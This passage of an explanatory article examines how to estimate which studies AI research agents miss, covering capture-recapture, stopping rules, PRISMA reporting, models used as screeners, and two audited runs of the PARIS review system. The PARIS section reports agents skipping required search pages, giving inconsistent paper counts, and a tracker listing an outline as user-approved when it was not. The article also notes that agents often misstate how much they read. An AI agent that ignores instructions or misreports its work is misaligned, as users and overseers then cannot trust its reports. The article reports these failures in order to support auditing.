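The nine runs together cited 157 papers, only three of which appeared in every run. Romanov and Niederer conclude that a single report captures only a fraction of the relevant literature, and they suggest pooling several runs, which roughly doubles the number of papers.

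Their counts also show what goes wrong when someone applies capture-recapture to repeated runs. A ChatGPT run cited about 20 papers, and two runs overlapped by 31%, so they shared nine or ten. The formula then gives a total of about 42 papers. Three runs had found 40, so a user who relied on ChatGPT alone would conclude that almost no papers were left to find.

The other tools' lists give different estimates. From the published totals, 17 papers must have been in both ChatGPT's pooled list and Claude's, which gives an estimate of about 190. ChatGPT and Gemini shared ten, which gives 264, and Claude and Gemini shared 12, which gives about 445. For the same question, the formula gives totals from 42 to 445, depending on which tools' lists are used.

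None of these numbers is a sound estimate of the literature's size. The prompt didn't ask for all the papers, and the formula needs lists that someone has screened for relevance. Gemini also cited three papers that don't exist, and included blogs and reviews although the prompt excluded them. But the gap between 42 and 190 is much too large for a few bad references to explain. Runs of one model probably use similar queries and similar criteria for which papers to cite, and they search the same index.

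Low agreement between runs doesn't prove that the runs are independent. Gemini's lists changed almost completely from run to run, but they all came from what Gemini's search can reach.

Romanov and Niederer suggest treating the papers that recur across runs and tools as a "high confidence set". Recurring papers are less likely to be fabricated or included by chance. They are also the easiest to find, so a reader who kept only those would lose the obscure studies that repeated runs tend to find.

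Tools from different companies aren't independent either. If the five tools in the Spanish plume test had been independent, together they would have found about 78 of the 102 articles. They found 57, probably because they faced many of the same access barriers.

Changing what a search can reach should therefore help more than changing the model. A user could run one search on the open web and another through a library subscription, or pair a keyword search with one that follows references from known papers. A different model and a differently worded request should also help somewhat. The second agent shouldn't see the first one's results, and it shouldn't be told to look for different papers, because that instruction forces the overlap down. If one user will screen both lists, it is better to mix them first to avoid judging one more generously.

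### Sampling what the agent rejected

A checker with the transcript can count how many of the records that the agent found but rejected should have been kept. In the invented case, ten of the rejected records are relevant studies.

A typical research agent finds only a small number of pages that it doesn't open. In *DRBench Pro*, Qwen3.8 Max left about 44 pages unopened per request, and a person could read their titles in a few minutes. When agents go through thousands of records, the checker has to take a random sample instead.

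Suppose an agent rejected 8,000 records, and a checker reads 300 of them at random and finds nothing relevant. If 1% of the rejected records were relevant, a sample of 300 would contain none of them only about 5% of the time, so the 95% upper limit is about 1%, or 80 studies. When a sample contains nothing relevant, this limit is roughly three divided by the sample size.

Whether 80 missed studies would matter depends on how many the agent kept. If it kept 1,000 relevant studies, its recall on the pile is at least 93%. If it kept 40, its recall could be as low as 33%. To rule out ten or more missed studies, the checker would have to read about 2,070 records, more than a quarter of the pile, without finding a relevant one.

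If the sample contains relevant records, the checker can use their share of the sample to estimate how many are in the whole pile. Three relevant records in a sample of 300 would give an estimate of about 80, with a 95% interval of about 27 to 230. At that point, it's probably better to fix the agent's screening and run it again.

A checker reviewing a sample of the records an agent rejected needs better judgement than the agent, or at least different judgement. If the same model judges the sample by the same criteria, it will probably reject the same studies again, so finding no errors would not show that the agent made none. Records usually contain only a title and a summary, which may not mention the relevant finding. The sample also leaves out any studies the searches never returned.

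### Rules for ending the screening

Reviewers who use software to rank records face a similar question before they finish. The software puts the records most likely to be relevant first, so relevant ones become rare as the reviewers read down the list. At some point, they want to leave the rest unread.

Reviewers commonly stop screening after a run of irrelevant records, such as 50 in a row. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020) show in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews* that this rule is flawed. A long run suggests that relevant records are rare among those left, but the rule doesn't take into account how many are left. If 2% of the unread records are relevant, stopping misses 10 studies when 500 records are unread and 400 when 20,000 are.

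Another approach is to estimate the number of relevant records from a random sample before starting, and stop after finding that many. *When to stop reviewing* (2026), which tests such rules in the screening program ASReview, gives an example in which five of 100 sampled records are relevant, so reviewers expect 500 in a set of 10,000. With a sample that small, the 95% interval is roughly 215 to 1,120. Larger samples don't solve the problem. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen calculated that with 20,000 records, 500 of them relevant, and a sample of 1,000, reviewers aiming for a recall of 95% would stop too early in 48% of cases. In another 29%, the estimate would be so high that they would read every record without reaching their target.

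Their own rule tests the claim that the reviewers have not yet found enough. It works as follows:

1. The reviewers choose a target recall and a confidence level, for example 95% for both.
2. They read ranked records until relevant ones become rare, then switch to drawing unread records at random.
3. They work out the smallest number of relevant records that must have been left at the switch if their recall is still below the target.
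4. They calculate the chance of drawing as few relevant records as they did if that many had been left. If the chance is below 5%, they stop.

In one test dataset of 5,999 records, the reviewers would have found 45 relevant records with 5,029 records still unread. If those 45 were less than 95% of all the relevant records, there would be at least 48 in total, so at least three would remain unread. To show that three or more are unlikely to remain, the reviewers would have to draw about 3,200 of the unread records without finding a relevant one. The dataset had 47 relevant records, so they had already reached the 95% target without knowing it.

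In another dataset, recall would have been below the target only if at least 13 of the 3,369 unread records were relevant. About 700 random draws without a relevant record would have been enough to reject that possibility. Showing that recall is high therefore takes a lot of screening when few relevant studies exist, which is common for narrow research questions.

Callaghan and Müller-Hansen simulated screening 100 times on each of 21 datasets from finished reviews, with a target of 95%.

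| Stopping rule | Times it missed the target | Average reading saved |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of unread records | 3.3% | 15% |
| Same test, applied to the latest ranked records | 1.0% | 17% |
| 50 irrelevant records in a row | 39% | 41% |
| Estimate from a sample at the start | 39.7% | most often none |

The second version treats the most recently read records as if they were a random sample. This is conservative as long as the ranking is better than chance, because those records are then more likely to be relevant than the unread ones. In both versions, a bad ranking only adds reading time, whereas with the simpler rules it can lower recall. One weakness is that reviewers repeat the test as they go, which gives it more chances to pass by luck. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen did not correct for this formally, though the simulations suggest that it does little harm.

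*Evaluation of semi-automated record screening methods for systematic reviews* (2025) reports no consensus on a rule for when to stop screening, and notes that most ready-made tools don't include one. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* (2025) examined 96 reviews in which software had excluded records without a human reading them. The reviewers didn't name their stopping rule in 57 of the reviews, and they discussed the risks in only seven. *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria* (Callaghan, Müller-Hansen and colleagues, 2024) argues for better rules.

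An agent could use the statistical rule on the records its searches return, but the guarantee would be weaker than in those simulations, where software ranked the records and human reviewers had decided which were relevant. An agent does both jobs, and the test treats its decisions as correct. If the agent fails to recognise a relevant study, that study counts as an irrelevant draw and makes stopping look safer than it is, so a person would have to judge at least the random sample.

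The rule also applies only to a fixed set of records. It can show that the agent has probably found 95% of the relevant records in that set, but not whether the agent should run another search to add more. Loe and Jensen tried to answer that question by comparing the top results of two academic search engines and recalculating the estimated coverage as they went down the lists. They tried 50 search terms and found no sensible stopping point for many of them. For a broad term like "rechargeable batteries", the engines' results had so little in common that the estimated total kept growing the further they looked. The comparison also fails when two engines return nearly the same results, because it then amounts to using one engine.

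### Counterevidence and subquestions

All these methods only count studies, so an agent with 95% recall could still have missed the only three studies, out of 60, that contradict its conclusion.

A seed set can include studies chosen because they disagree with the expected answer. If the agent finds 16 of the 17 seeds that agree and one of the three that disagree, its overall score is 85% even though it missed most of the contrary seeds. Three seeds are too few to measure anything precisely, but missing two of them is a good reason to search specifically for contrary evidence. A user could also choose a few seeds for every subquestion, which would reveal, for example, if the agent had found nothing on harms.

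Capture-recapture is harder to adapt. Splitting the studies by subquestion or by direction of result leaves overlaps too small to give useful estimates. If two agents both leave harms out of their plans, studies of harms don't enter the calculation, so estimated coverage can look excellent even though those studies are missing.

None of these methods checks how a report describes the studies it cites, so a trial counts as covered even if the report omits the trial's contrary findings.

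The table lists what each method assumes and what it can't detect.

| Method | What it assumes | Missing studies it can't detect | Counterevidence and subquestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed set | The seeds are as hard to find as other studies, and the agent hasn't seen them | Studies unlike the seeds, often the obscure ones | Invisible unless some seeds are contrary or cover each subquestion |
| Relative recall | The pooled searches together missed little | Anything that every search in the pool missed | Misses contrary studies and subquestions that the pool lacks |
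| Quasi-gold standard | The chosen journals and years resemble the rest | Studies published elsewhere or at other times | Misses contrary results that appear mainly in other venues, and subquestions outside the screening criteria |
| Capture-recapture | The searches are independent, every study is equally easy to find, and both lists contain only relevant studies | Studies that neither search could reach | Misses any subquestion that both searches skipped, and contrary studies that both rank low |
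| Sample of rejected records | The sample is random, and the checker recognises a relevant study | Studies that no search returned | Misses a subquestion that nobody searched for or that the checker's criteria leave out |
| Statistical stopping rule | The pile is fixed, the final draws are random, and every relevance decision is correct | Studies outside the pile | Can allow a stop while the few unread relevant studies are all contrary or all on one subquestion |

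## What systematic reviewers do about missed studies, and how far it carries over to agents

Reviewers rarely measure how many studies they have missed. They rely mainly on procedures that make misses less likely and easier for others to spot. A 1980s experiment with lawyers shows why a searcher's feeling of having found enough can't replace those procedures.

### Lawyers who believed they had found 75%

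Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, tested IBM's search system STAIRS on just under 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages, held for the defence in a large corporate lawsuit. The two main defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals who knew the case turned them into queries. The lawyers judged the results and could ask for as many further searches as they liked. They had said they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents, and searching on a request ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that he or she was satisfied.

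Blair and Maron then estimated what the searches had missed. For most requests, under 2% of the file was relevant, so a random sample of the whole file would have contained almost no relevant documents. They instead sampled parts of the unretrieved documents where they expected to find many relevant ones, and the lawyers judged these samples without knowing where they came from. Across 40 of the requests, average recall was 20% and average precision was 79%. The 20% is an upper bound, because relevant documents outside the sampled parts weren't counted. Inconsistent judgements can't explain the result, since the lawyers were almost perfectly consistent when they unknowingly judged the same documents again.

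The lawyers saw only what the searches returned, and about four in five of those documents were relevant, so they could easily have assumed the searches were thorough. To look for evidence of this, Blair and Maron checked whether precision was higher on requests where the lawyer accepted the first set of results. It was higher, at 85.4%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The searches failed mostly because people use different words for the same thing. The lawyers wanted everything about an accident, but some people had written "event", "difficulty" or "the subject of your last letter" instead. For another request, the paralegals had used three key terms, and Blair and Maron found 26 more that led to further relevant documents. They spent over 40 hours tracing one device through five names and stopped only because they ran out of time.

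Long queries made the problem worse. A query that requires five terms finds a document only if the searcher thinks of all five and the document contains all five. If each of these ten events has an independent 70% chance, the query finds 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, of the relevant documents. If each has a 50% chance, it finds about one in a thousand.

When a lawyer ran the searches for five of the requests, average recall was 15.2%, compared with 10.7% for the paralegals. The difference could easily have been chance, so having lawyers do their own searches was not an obvious fix.

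The 20% figure shouldn't be applied to research agents, which can try dozens of synonyms in minutes, often with search engines that match meaning as well as words. But much like the lawyers, a person who reads an agent's report sees a set of mostly relevant documents and can't see what was missed. Blair and Maron needed six months, eight people and almost half a million dollars to find out how much was missing.

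### Fixing the plan and widening the search

Systematic reviewers use checklists to report their procedures. *The PRISMA 2020 statement* (Page, McKenzie et al., 2021) sets out the main one, which has 27 items. *PRISMA-S* (Rethlefsen, Kirtley et al., 2021) adds 16 items on the search alone. Both checklists cover how reviewers report their work, not how well they do it, so a team can complete every item after a poor search.

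Before searching, a team normally writes a protocol that fixes the question, the sources and the criteria for including a study. Reviewers who follow PRISMA 2020 also describe any later changes to the protocol. A reader can then compare the protocol with the finished review and see whether the team dropped an outcome or added an exclusion rule later.

Without a protocol, readers can't compare what a review did with what was planned. Altammami, Ares-Rufo and colleagues (2026) disclose in *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development* that they registered their methods only after doing the review and added a fourth theme to the original three along the way. Their openness helps, but readers still have to take their word for what the original plan was.

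An agent's plan could serve as its protocol if software saved it before the first search. A user who asked about benefits, costs and harms could then see whether the plan left out harms.

Reviewers search several databases because, as Rethlefsen and colleagues explain, no single database holds every eligible study. In the invented case, a second database might hold some of the 20 studies beyond the tool's reach. Reviewers following PRISMA-S name each database, include the queries exactly as they ran them, and justify any limits on date or language. They also report whether anyone else reviewed the search. A colleague reading the queries might notice that "incident" is missing from a search for accidents.

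Following citations also gets around the vocabulary problem, since an author who uses an unusual term may still cite the same papers as everyone else. Abogunrin, Liu and Zerbini (2026), in *A systematic literature review (SLR) on the adoption of artificial intelligence-assisted SLRS*, found 103 articles through three databases and nine more in their reference lists. Following citations helps less when researchers in a field avoid citing papers that disagree with them.

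### One screener or two

Reviewers then decide which records are relevant, usually from titles and abstracts. *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies* (Gartlehner, Affengruber and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised trial of this step on Cochrane Crowd, an online platform for volunteers. The 280 participants made 24,942 decisions on 2,000 abstracts, and the right answers came from two published systematic reviews.

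| | One screener | Two screeners |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant studies missed (95% interval) | 13% (9% to 19%) | 3% (1% to 5%) |
| Irrelevant abstracts kept | 21% | 31% |

These miss rates fit a rule that keeps an abstract if either person wants it. If the two people's mistakes were independent, both would miss the same study about 1.8% of the time (the 13.4% miss rate for one person, squared). The trial's figure was 2.5% before rounding, so the second person caught most of what the first had missed.

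The 13% miss rate is probably too high for professionals. Waffenschmidt and colleagues (2019) gathered four evaluations of single screening, covering nine reviewers. The median share of missed studies was 3% for the six experienced reviewers and 13% for the three less experienced ones. However, one screening by an experienced reviewer missed 21%, and one by a less experienced reviewer missed 58%, so a team that relies on one person can still miss many studies.

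In the invented case, a single volunteer screening the 30 studies that the search found would wrongly exclude about four of them, and a pair would wrongly exclude about one. Neither would recover the 30 studies that the search missed. A second screener therefore prevents a fairly small share of the omissions, though an important one if it includes the largest trial.

### Publishing the count

Reviewers who follow PRISMA 2020 report how many records they found and how many remained after each step, ideally in a flow diagram. They also cite studies that appear to meet the criteria but that they excluded, with an explanation. Altammami and colleagues give a typical count:

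| Step | Records or reports left | Removed at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Found in two databases and through citations | 2,577 | |
| After removing duplicates | 1,679 | 898 |
| After screening titles and abstracts | 229 | 1,450 |
| Full text obtained | 204 | 25 |
| Included | 47 | 157, with a reason for each |

The reviewers state that they couldn't obtain 25 reports. Of the 204 they did obtain, 23% were eligible, so a reader can estimate that the review lacks about six studies if the same share of the 25 were eligible. The reviewers also excluded one study, which met every other criterion, because it was in Spanish. A reader who disagrees with that rule can see that it removed only that study.

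Rethlefsen and colleagues describe compliance with the search items of the older 2009 checklist as low. Even when a librarian was among the authors, only 64% of reviews included a reproducible search. Page and colleagues cite evidence that reviews using the 2009 checklist were reported more completely overall, but the improvement seems weakest for the items that bear on omissions.

Each procedure exposes different omissions:

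| Procedure | What it can expose | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol fixed in advance | A skipped subquestion, or an exclusion rule added later | A subquestion that the protocol also lacks |
| Several databases | A source missing from one of them | A source in none of them, or described in other words |
| Following citations | A source that the queries' wording missed | A source that no paper in the set cites |
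| Two screeners | A relevant record that one person rejected | A record that no search returned |
| Published count with reasons | An unstated exclusion, or a claim of completeness that the numbers contradict | Anything that never entered the count |

### Models as screeners

Reviewers use AI for screening more than for any other step. Abogunrin and colleagues counted 134 uses of AI tools in 111 health reviews, and 88 of those uses were for screening titles and abstracts. They conclude that no tool worked fully autonomously, although custom software did all the citation screening in one review.

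Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd (2025), in *LLM4SCREENLIT*, explain why the usual scores hide missed studies. They reanalysed Delgado-Chaves and colleagues' evaluation of 18 models on three biomedical reviews. In 46 of the 54 results, the model rejected more than half of the relevant studies. In one review, 172 of about 4,500 records were relevant, and the small model Gemma 7B rejected everything but was still 96% accurate. Llama 3.1 8B found 82 of the relevant studies but was only 92% accurate.

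Those models are small and old, so their rates are weak evidence about current ones, but the scoring problem remains. On another set of 9,695 articles, the model with the best accuracy missed 63.3% of the relevant studies. The model that scored best when a missed study was weighted ten times as heavily as a wrongly included one missed 5.8%. Of 29 papers that Madeyski and colleagues collected on models as screeners, only 24% reported the full counts of right and wrong decisions needed to detect this problem.

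They also object that Delgado-Chaves and colleagues left out the records that a model failed to classify, which in a real review would go to a person. An agent that skips a page it couldn't parse has excluded it without a reason, and the report would look the same as if the page were irrelevant.

A stronger model misses far fewer studies. *Accelerating the pace and accuracy of systematic reviews using AI* (Zhan, Suvada and colleagues, 2025) tested a screening tool built on a 2023 version of GPT-4 on the records of four published reviews. The tool rejected two of the 164 studies that the human reviewers had included, and kept 992 records that they had excluded. A person would have to go through those 992, but keeping an irrelevant record is a much less serious mistake than losing a relevant study.

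Running a model twice is probably a poor substitute for a second screener, because both runs tend to make the same mistakes. Two runs of the GPT-4 tool agreed on 95.4% of titles and abstracts.

Zhan and colleagues treated the human decisions as correct, so they counted it as an error when the tool kept a study that the humans had missed. This matters more as models improve. Cao and colleagues (2025) reported in a preprint that their system, otto-SR, caught 96.7% of relevant studies in screening, compared with 81.7% for human reviewers. They then used it to reproduce and update 12 Cochrane reviews. If a system misses 3% of relevant studies and people miss 18%, some of its apparent false alarms will be relevant studies that the published review lacks, and someone has to read the disputed papers to identify them.

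Claims that a model searches better than people depend on how good the human searches were. Wang and colleagues (2025) evaluated a system called TrialMind, which found 71% to 83% of the studies in 100 published reviews, while searches written by humans found 14% to 23%. The teams behind those reviews had found all of these studies, so the human searches in the comparison must have been much weaker than a real review's.

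### Agents that run the whole review

Cruz, Ghanem and colleagues (2026), in *PARIS*, describe a system that takes agents through most of these procedures. A conducting agent directs 15 specialised ones, which plan the search, query databases, screen records and write. Each agent saves its work to a file and is instructed to log every query exactly as sent. The system stops three times for a person to decide which borderline records to include, whether the collection is adequate and whether the outline is acceptable. Its developers judge that it fully supports eight of the 27 PRISMA 2020 items and partly supports 11. They ran it twice in October 2026 and then audited the files.

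The first run, on Claude Opus 5.5, reviewed research on AI chatbots and university students' learning. The template specified "about 200 papers", so the search agent took only the first page of results for each query, although its instructions required every page. Each query matched between 18,336 and 94,521 records, most of them presumably irrelevant. The agents included 79 studies. Only one was from before 2023, and none tested the older chatbots that follow fixed rules.

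A reader of the finished review could easily have concluded that hardly anyone had studied such chatbots. An agent that assesses the collection reported the gap, and the researcher asked for a second round, which brought the total to 100 studies, 19 of them from before 2023. The new database queries returned 238 records, 17 of which ended up in the review. Following references produced ten more records, seven of which were included. Those ten came from the reference lists of studies the agents had already accepted, so a high hit rate was likely, but finding them this way still took little effort.

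The system recommends improving a collection that scores below 65 out of 100. The first collection scored 74.6, so the overall score would not have prompted the second round. Cruz and colleagues acknowledge that the score measures how coherent a collection is, and that a collection can score high while missing relevant studies.

The second run, on Claude Sonnet 4.6, reviewed AI tools for systematic reviews, and nobody asked for another round. The search agent's web tool cut results short, so the agent captured only five or six records for most queries. None of the 123 included papers dealt with automated removal of duplicates or with registering protocols. Such a review is meant partly to point out what a field has neglected, and these two subjects would have looked like gaps. Cruz and colleagues attribute both absences to the search because they knew of published tools for removing duplicates,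 but a user who had come to the review to learn about the field wouldn't have known of those tools.

The run included 93.9% of the records it screened, a rate that should have raised suspicion. It made the search look very precise because the search agent had discarded off-topic records before anyone counted them. The agents also gave inconsistent totals, with 114 in one summary, 117 in a table, 125 in the decision log and 123 in the dataset. Two accepted papers were lost along the way, and the agent that reviewed the manuscript noticed none of these problems. Curation counts stayed consistent in the first run, where the conducting agent recalculated them from the decision logs at every step.

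The human checkpoints were weaker in practice than in design. In the first run, the researcher told the conducting agent to decide all 72 borderline records itself. In the second, the tracker listed the outline as approved by the user, but the outline file was still marked as awaiting approval.

These are two runs by the system's developers, on different topics and with different models, so they can't be used to estimate a failure rate. They are an unusually candid record of how such a review can go wrong. Cruz and colleagues conclude that agents can silently skip instructions written in prose, and that ordinary code should handle retrieval and counting. They advise users to "audit the artifacts, not the summaries".

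### What the review organisations accept

Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, which produce or set standards for evidence reviews, issued a joint position statement on AI in 2025. Cruz and colleagues cite it to support keeping people accountable for the important decisions in a review. They also quote the 2026 ARISMA guidelines, which describe AI as an "inspected, benchmarked, logged, and reversible assistant rather than an autonomous reviewer".

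Agencies that advise health systems on which treatments to pay for have been slow to issue guidance on AI. In October 2025, Abogunrin and colleagues checked the websites of all 53 members of the agencies' international network. Only the German, British and Canadian agencies had published official guidance on using AI to gather evidence. The German agency's methods allow validated software to assist with screening, and the British position covers using AI to help with search strategies and ranking records.

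All of this guidance is for teams of reviewers who can check what the software does. Someone who uses a commercial research agent usually works alone and reads only the report, so the report has to include the information that a review team would have recorded.

### A coverage statement for an agent's report

An agent could condense PRISMA's items into a half-page statement at the end of its report and attach the full lists. The table gives an example statement for the invented case, assuming the user asked about a treatment's benefits, costs and harms and the searches returned 75 records, 30 of them relevant.

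| Entry | Example | Where the entry should come from |
|---|---|---|
| Queries run | 12 queries in one search tool, listed word for word with the date; the tool reported 1,900 matches and returned 75 | Transcript |
| Sources unreachable | Four pages behind a paywall; two subscription databases not searched | Transcript for the failed pages; a list drawn up by a person for the databases |
| Records opened | 20 of 75, of which 14 in full | Transcript |
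| Exclusions with reasons | 51 records rejected on title or abstract; five studies read but not cited, each with a reason | Transcript for the lists; the agent for the reasons |
| Subquestions unanswered | Harms: no query and no source | A separate check of the request against the transcript and the report |
| Contrary findings sought | Two queries worded against the conclusion; nine records returned, none opened | Transcript for the queries and openings; a person or another model to judge their direction |

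Ordinary software should fill in everything it can get from the transcript. Agents often misstate how much they have read, and the counts in the second PARIS run drifted even though the agent had no apparent motive to mislead. Software can count the pages opened accurately, provided the agent can't edit the record.

The first entry needs both the number of matches and the number of records retrieved. The log of the first PARIS run included both, so a reader could see that the search had matched tens of thousands of records but retrieved only one page of them. With only "240 records retrieved", a reader could not have seen that gap.

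A transcript records only the databases that the agent tried, so someone who knows the field has to list the sources that a good search would include. Developers could keep such lists for common fields. For an unusual question, the statement can at least name the sources the agent used, so that an expert can see what is missing.

Only the agent can say why it rejected a study. It should record the reason when it decides, because a reason written after the conclusion may have been chosen to fit it. The PARIS screening agent writes a sentence for each record, which also lets a person check a few. If all five unused studies in the invented case had found no effect and the stated reason was small samples, a reader could see whether the cited studies were any larger.

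The agent is a poor judge of which subquestions it left unanswered, since it may never have recognised them as part of the request. Another model, or the user, should check the review against the request.

The last entry lets a reader tell whether an agent looked for contrary evidence and found none, or didn't look. In the example, the agent ran the queries but opened none of the results, which is closer to not looking. Having to publish this entry would also give an agent some reason to open a few results.

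Readers still have to take part of the statement on trust. They can't tell whether the agent gave a true reason for excluding a study without opening the study. A page that entered the agent's context may have had no influence on the report, and a query meant to find evidence against the conclusion may have been worded too badly to find any. Attaching the full lists lets readers check for these problems but doesn't rule them out.

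The statement also can't show how many studies the agent never found. The accurate entry for that number is "unknown" unless the user adds an estimate from held-back papers or a second search.

A very incomplete report can therefore end with a complete and truthful coverage statement. The lawyers in Blair and Maron's study knew which documents they had received, had judged every one, and had written down their reasons for each new search. A coverage statement compiled from those records would have been accurate, but nothing in it would have shown them that they were missing four fifths of the evidence.
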